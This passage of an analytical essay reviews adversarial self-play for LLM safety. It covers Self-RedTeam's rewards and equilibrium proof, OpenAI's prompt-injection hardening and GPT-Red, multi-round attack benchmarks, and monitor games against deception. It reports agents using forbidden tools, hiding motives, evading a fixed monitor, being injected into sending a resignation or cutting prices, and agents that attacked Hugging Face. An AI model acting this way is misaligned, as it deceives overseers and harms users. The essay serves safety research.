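4. The program turns these three labels into a reward for the defender and gives the attacker the opposite.
5. One update trains both roles, with a separate comparison of rewards within each role.

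The reward has one part for harm and one for refusing at the right time. If each part is worth one point, the defender earns:

| Request | Reply | Harm | Refusal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| Harmful | Harmful answer | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Harmful | Harmless answer | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Harmless | Harmless answer | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| Harmless | Refusal | +1 | −1 | 0 |

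The harmless requests keep the defender from refusing everything. The third row shows a weakness in the rewards, since the defender earns less for answering a harmful request with harmless advice than for refusing it. Both roles also earn a small reward for using the right format, and the attacker earns another for preserving the request's original intent. Liu and colleagues mix in training on ordinary conversations to keep the model useful.

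### Why a learning defender draws out more varied attacks

Suppose one attack works 90% of the time and another 40%. Against a fixed defender, RL gradually trains the attacker to use the first attack almost exclusively. If the defender learns to cut that attack's success rate to 10%, the second becomes the better choice. In *Multi-agent RL for Provably Robust LLM Safety*, Jaques argues that this pressure eventually makes the attacker cover every possible attack.

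The experiment supports the first part of this argument. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o to sort about 250 attacks from each attacker into 35 known tactics. The attacker that trained against a fixed defender used one tactic in 86% of its attacks, while the self-play attacker used its most common tactic in 30%. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* describes similar repetition in earlier automated attackers.

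However, self-play did not come close to covering every attack. Five of the 35 tactics made up 99% of the self-play attacker's output. By one measure, its attacks were only 4% more varied in meaning than before training, so self-play seems mainly to have prevented a loss of variety. The defender might also forget how to resist an old attack while learning to resist a new one. Opponent pools address this cycling problem.

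### The claim about equilibrium

Liu and colleagues prove that if the game reaches a Nash equilibrium, the defender answers every request safely. In the proof, an unsafe reply earns the defender −1 and a safe one at least 0. Suppose some request still got an unsafe reply at equilibrium. The attacker could send that request every time, so the defender's average reward would be −1. But the defender could do better by refusing everything, which earns at least 0, so the game would not be at equilibrium.

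The proof depends on the judge being right. Suppose the judge detects one kind of harm, such as instructions for a weapon, but misses another, such as subtly dangerous medical advice. It gives 0 for a refusal, −1 for an answer it labels harmful and +1 for an answer it labels helpful. The table shows the defender's rewards for two harmful requests.

| Defender's policy | Request with recognised harm | Request with missed harm |
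|---|---|---|
| Refuse both | 0 | 0 |
| Answer only the second | 0 | +1 |
| Answer both | −1 | +1 |

The second policy meets the condition of the theorem, since no reward is below 0, yet it does harm whenever somebody makes the second request. It earns at least as much as refusing both requests, and more whenever the second request comes up. The attacker loses a point each time it sends that request, so it learns to avoid the weakness that the developers need to find.

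The theorem also assumes that the attacker can express every possible attack. In Self-RedTeam, the attacker rewrites a given request in a single message, so the game never includes attacks spread over a conversation. A further assumption is that training reaches equilibrium. Liu and colleagues say they do not prove this, and their runs stop after 200 updates.

The proof also assumes that the defender always gives the same reply to the same request, but a language model's replies vary. When they do, the equilibrium limits only the average reward for a request that the attacker never sends. A defender that gave a good answer (+1) half the time and a harmful one (−1) the other half would average 0, which could satisfy the condition.

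### How much safer did the models become?

The table compares Self-RedTeam with RL that uses a fixed set of requests. Both methods also trained the model on ordinary conversations. The first four columns give the percentage of harmful requests that drew a harmful answer. The last gives the percentage of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that the model answered.

| Model | WildGuardTest | WildJailbreak | DAN | HarmBench | Harmless requests answered |
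|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 23.7 | 67.5 | 54.0 | 25.9 | 98.4 |
| With fixed requests | 10.2 | 25.9 | 23.0 | 13.7 | 94.1 |
| With self-play | 9.4 | 21.4 | 23.9 | 14.4 | 93.6 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, original | 16.9 | 74.2 | 21.7 | 13.1 | 99.2 |
| With fixed requests | 12.2 | 50.5 | 10.4 | 8.4 | 98.8 |
| With self-play | 8.0 | 37.2 | 10.6 | 6.4 | 96.9 |

Self-play made both models much safer, but training on fixed requests achieved most of the same improvement. On WildJailbreak, fixed requests produced nine tenths of the gain that self-play did for Llama and about two thirds for Qwen. Self-play's advantage is clearest on that test, which comes from the same collection as the training requests. On DAN, self-play did slightly worse than fixed requests for both models.

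Even this advantage may come from the self-play defender's practice on disguised requests rather than from having an opponent that learns. The fixed set appears to contain only plain requests. A fairer comparison would train the other defender on a fixed set of disguised requests.

The FAR.AI summary of Jaques's talk reports a 95% reduction in harmful outputs with 5% more refusals. In the talk, she first says "up to 95%", and the paper supports the figure only as a maximum. Llama's rate of harmful answers to undisguised requests in WildGuardTest fell from 6.3% to 0.3%, or about 95%. For the four models that already had safety training, the average improvement across nine tests with harmful requests was between 33% and 45%.

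The refusal figure also seems to come from Llama, which answered 98.4% of suspicious-looking harmless requests before training and 93.6% after. This drop of about five percentage points quadrupled the share Llama failed to answer, from 1.6% to 6.4%. On XSTest, another set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, Llama answered slightly more after training.

The paper's abstract has a similar problem. It reports that self-play gives 65.5% better robustness on WildJailbreak than training against fixed attacks. That number matches the result for a Llama model whose safety training had been removed, in a comparison where only the self-play method also trained on ordinary conversations. When both methods include the conversations, the improvement is 44%, and the self-play model answers fewer harmless requests (80.6%, compared with 89.4% for the model trained against fixed attacks).

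A model can score well on safety by refusing harmless requests along with harmful ones. Liu and colleagues also tested latent adversarial training, an earlier defence that disturbs a model's internal activity during training. It cut Llama's harmful answers on HarmBench to 2.3%, but the model then answered only 0.4% of XSTest's harmless questions. Private reasoning seems to reduce such unnecessary refusals. The self-play Llama answered 53% of suspicious-looking harmless requests without private reasoning or the ordinary conversations, and 85% with private reasoning.

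To check whether the models had only learned to get good ratings from WildGuard, the researchers trained one with a different judge. WildGuard still rated it much safer than the original. Attacks also succeeded less often according to other judges. The gains are therefore unlikely to depend on one judge's quirks, though these checks cannot detect harms that all the judges miss.

Attacks spread over several messages remained effective after self-play. An automated attacker that could plan over a conversation achieved 44 of 50 harmful goals against the original 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and 40 after self-play. For the 14-billion-parameter model, the number fell from 38 to 33. Both models had been trained only against single-message attacks.

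### Agents that read what strangers write

An assistant that browses the web or reads email faces a further danger, because anyone can write text that it will read. In a prompt injection, someone plants instructions in that text to make the assistant act against its user's wishes. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company used RL to train an attacker against its own browser agent. Before settling on an attack, the attacker could try it on a simulated copy of the agent and read the copy's private reasoning, which outside attackers cannot see.

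In one demonstration, a user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply. The agent came across a planted email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent on such attacks and released it to all Atlas users. The company still considers prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", though the equilibrium theorem might suggest a more optimistic view.

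OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports a larger project that trained an attacker, GPT-Red, together with a varied group of defenders. The attacker earned a reward when an injection worked, and the defenders earned one for resisting it and finishing their original task. Rewarding task completion serves the same purpose as the harmless requests in Self-RedTeam, since an agent that stops working whenever it sees unfamiliar text earns nothing. Wallace (2026), in *GPT-Red*, calls the project the largest documented safety training run for a language model.

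GPT-Red found a working attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of a set of unfamiliar scenarios, compared with 13% for human red teamers. It also attacked an AI agent that was running a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item and offer it at the same price, and cancel another customer's order.

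OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of GPT-5.6 that fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. On OpenAI's hardest test of direct injections, it fails one sixth as often as the best model of four months earlier. OpenAI says the training did not reduce the model's ordinary abilities or make it refuse more legitimate requests.

The 0.05% failure rate is weak evidence about new attackers, because GPT-Red finished training before GPT-5.6 learned from its attacks and had no chance to adapt to the new model. OpenAI could resume training GPT-Red against GPT-5.6 Sol and report how much the failure rate rises. OpenAI does say that further self-play has found new threats to existing models.

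GPT-Red's training rewards defenders for ignoring a hostile outsider's instructions, but it does not also test whether they would break the rules to finish a difficult assignment. This gap matters because the agents that attacked Hugging Face, some of which ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, were not obeying a hostile outsider.

### Why one attempt is a poor test

Many safety tests try each attack on a fixed list once. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) instead lets one language model attack another for up to 15 rounds. The attacker sees the earlier replies and can change its approach, while the defender starts afresh each round. The benchmark has 21 scenarios, and the main experiment pairs three attackers with three defenders in 945 contests.

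Between 0% and 1% of attacks succeeded on the first attempt, but between 8.3% and 19.0% succeeded over 15 rounds. A developer who measured only first attempts would conclude that the defenders were almost perfectly safe.

Persistence alone could explain much of this difference. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, at least one of 15 would succeed 14% of the time (1 − 0.99¹⁵). Comparing these contests with 15 separate first attempts would show how much adaptation adds. The difference should concern developers either way, because a real attacker can also try again.

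The average over all scenarios can hide a serious weakness. Attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6 in 8.3% of contests and against GPT-5.4 in 11.1%, a difference too small to rank them. But in one scenario, attacks succeeded in 60% of contests against Opus (nine of 15), compared with one in 15 against GPT-5.4.

The choice of attacker also matters. Together, the three attackers found up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best of them found alone. This supports OpenAI's use of many defenders and suggests that varied attackers would help too. *Adaptive Adversaries* also replays recorded attacks to test separately whether they work again on the same model and whether they work on another.

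### Games that reward honesty

Attacker and defender games teach a model to resist other people's bad intentions, while other games are meant to make the model's own answers honest or easy to check. In a prover-verifier game, which Anil and colleagues proposed in 2021, a prover tries to convince a verifier that its answer is correct. Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI applied the idea to language models solving school mathematics problems in 2024. A helpful prover earned reward for correct solutions that a smaller verifier accepted, a sneaky prover earned reward for wrong solutions that the verifier accepted, and the verifier learned to tell correct solutions from wrong ones. As training went on, people became better at checking the helpful prover's solutions and worse at spotting the sneaky prover's mistakes.

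Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, address a different problem, which is that the person or program giving the reward often sees only the final result. An agent can then earn full marks by cheating on the way. In their game, a second model, the monitor, reads everything the agent did and tries to expose any deception. A third model, the verifier, does not learn and checks the monitor's evidence. The agent's total reward is

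R − λV

where R is the reward for the visible result, V is the verified score for deception and λ is the strength of the penalty. If a deceptive success earns 1, λ is 1.2 and the monitor always proves the deception, the agent ends up with −0.2. But if the monitor catches only half of the cases, deception still earns 0.4 on average, so the penalty works only when detection is reliable.

Li and colleagues prove that, with a perfect verifier and a large enough penalty, the monitor is accurate and the agent honest at every equilibrium of their game. The verifier can also make limited errors without removing the monitor's incentive to report correctly. Suppose it should give the monitor 0 for correctly reporting no deception and −1 for a false accusation. If its scores can be wrong by up to 0.4, the correct report still gets at least −0.4 and the false accusation at most −0.6, so the correct report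 scores higher. Once errors exceed half the gap between the intended scores, the order can reverse.

The researchers tested the method on search, shopping and role-play tasks. In the search and shopping tasks, agents had access to forbidden tools that made the work easier. In the role-play tasks, agents had a hidden motive or mistake, and a user asked about it. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B, in percent.

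| Training | Search: success without cheating | Search: used the forbidden tool | Shopping: success without cheating | Role-play: deceptive replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 69.0 |
| Task reward only | 0.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 30.9 |
| With a fixed monitor | 37.6 | 24.8 | 80.5 | 96.6 |
| With a learning monitor | 47.4 | 0.0 | 85.9 | 7.2 |

Training on task reward alone pushed deception to nearly 100% in the search task but made the model less deceptive in the role-play, although Li and colleagues write that deception rose to nearly 100% in every task. Their case for a monitor that learns is stronger. With one type of fixed monitor, deception first fell and then rose sharply, as the agent found wording that the monitor missed. A learning monitor worked just as well when it had three billion weights, far fewer than the agent.

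The theorem gives less assurance in practice than Li and colleagues suggest. It limits the verifier's worst error on any case, but they check this limit using average error rates. Their best verifier wrongly rejected 9% of valid accusations. If those rejections were mostly for one kind of deception, the agent could learn to use it, just as Self-RedTeam's defender could exploit a harm that its judge misses. The tests also cover only the kinds of task used in training, so they do not show that the agents became more honest on other kinds.

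### The attacker that remains

Training a strong attacker creates a tool that someone could misuse. When one model plays both roles, the safer defender's weights also contain the attacker's skill. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (Wang, Wang and colleagues) also uses this arrangement. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* instead trains two separate models, so its developers can release the defender without the attacker.

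Sharing weights can also weaken the attacker. In Self-RedTeam, the Llama attacker refused to rewrite about a quarter of its requests, while the Qwen attackers almost never refused. Liu and colleagues think Llama's safety training had carried over into the attacking role. The refusals give some hope that a model can resist being used as an attacker, but they also left the defender with less practice.

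Liu and colleagues suggest three safeguards for their models: standing instructions to refuse requests that resemble the attacker's training prompt, a separate program that checks inputs and outputs, and an agreement that people must accept before downloading the weights. They acknowledge that instructions alone cannot stop a determined user. Anyone who has the weights can also run the model without the instructions or the checking program, so the agreement would be the only safeguard left.

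OpenAI keeps GPT-Red for internal use and releases only the models that learn from its attacks. This is safer than releasing a model trained both to attack and to defend, as long as OpenAI can contain GPT-Red. The company failed to contain the agents that attacked Hugging Face.
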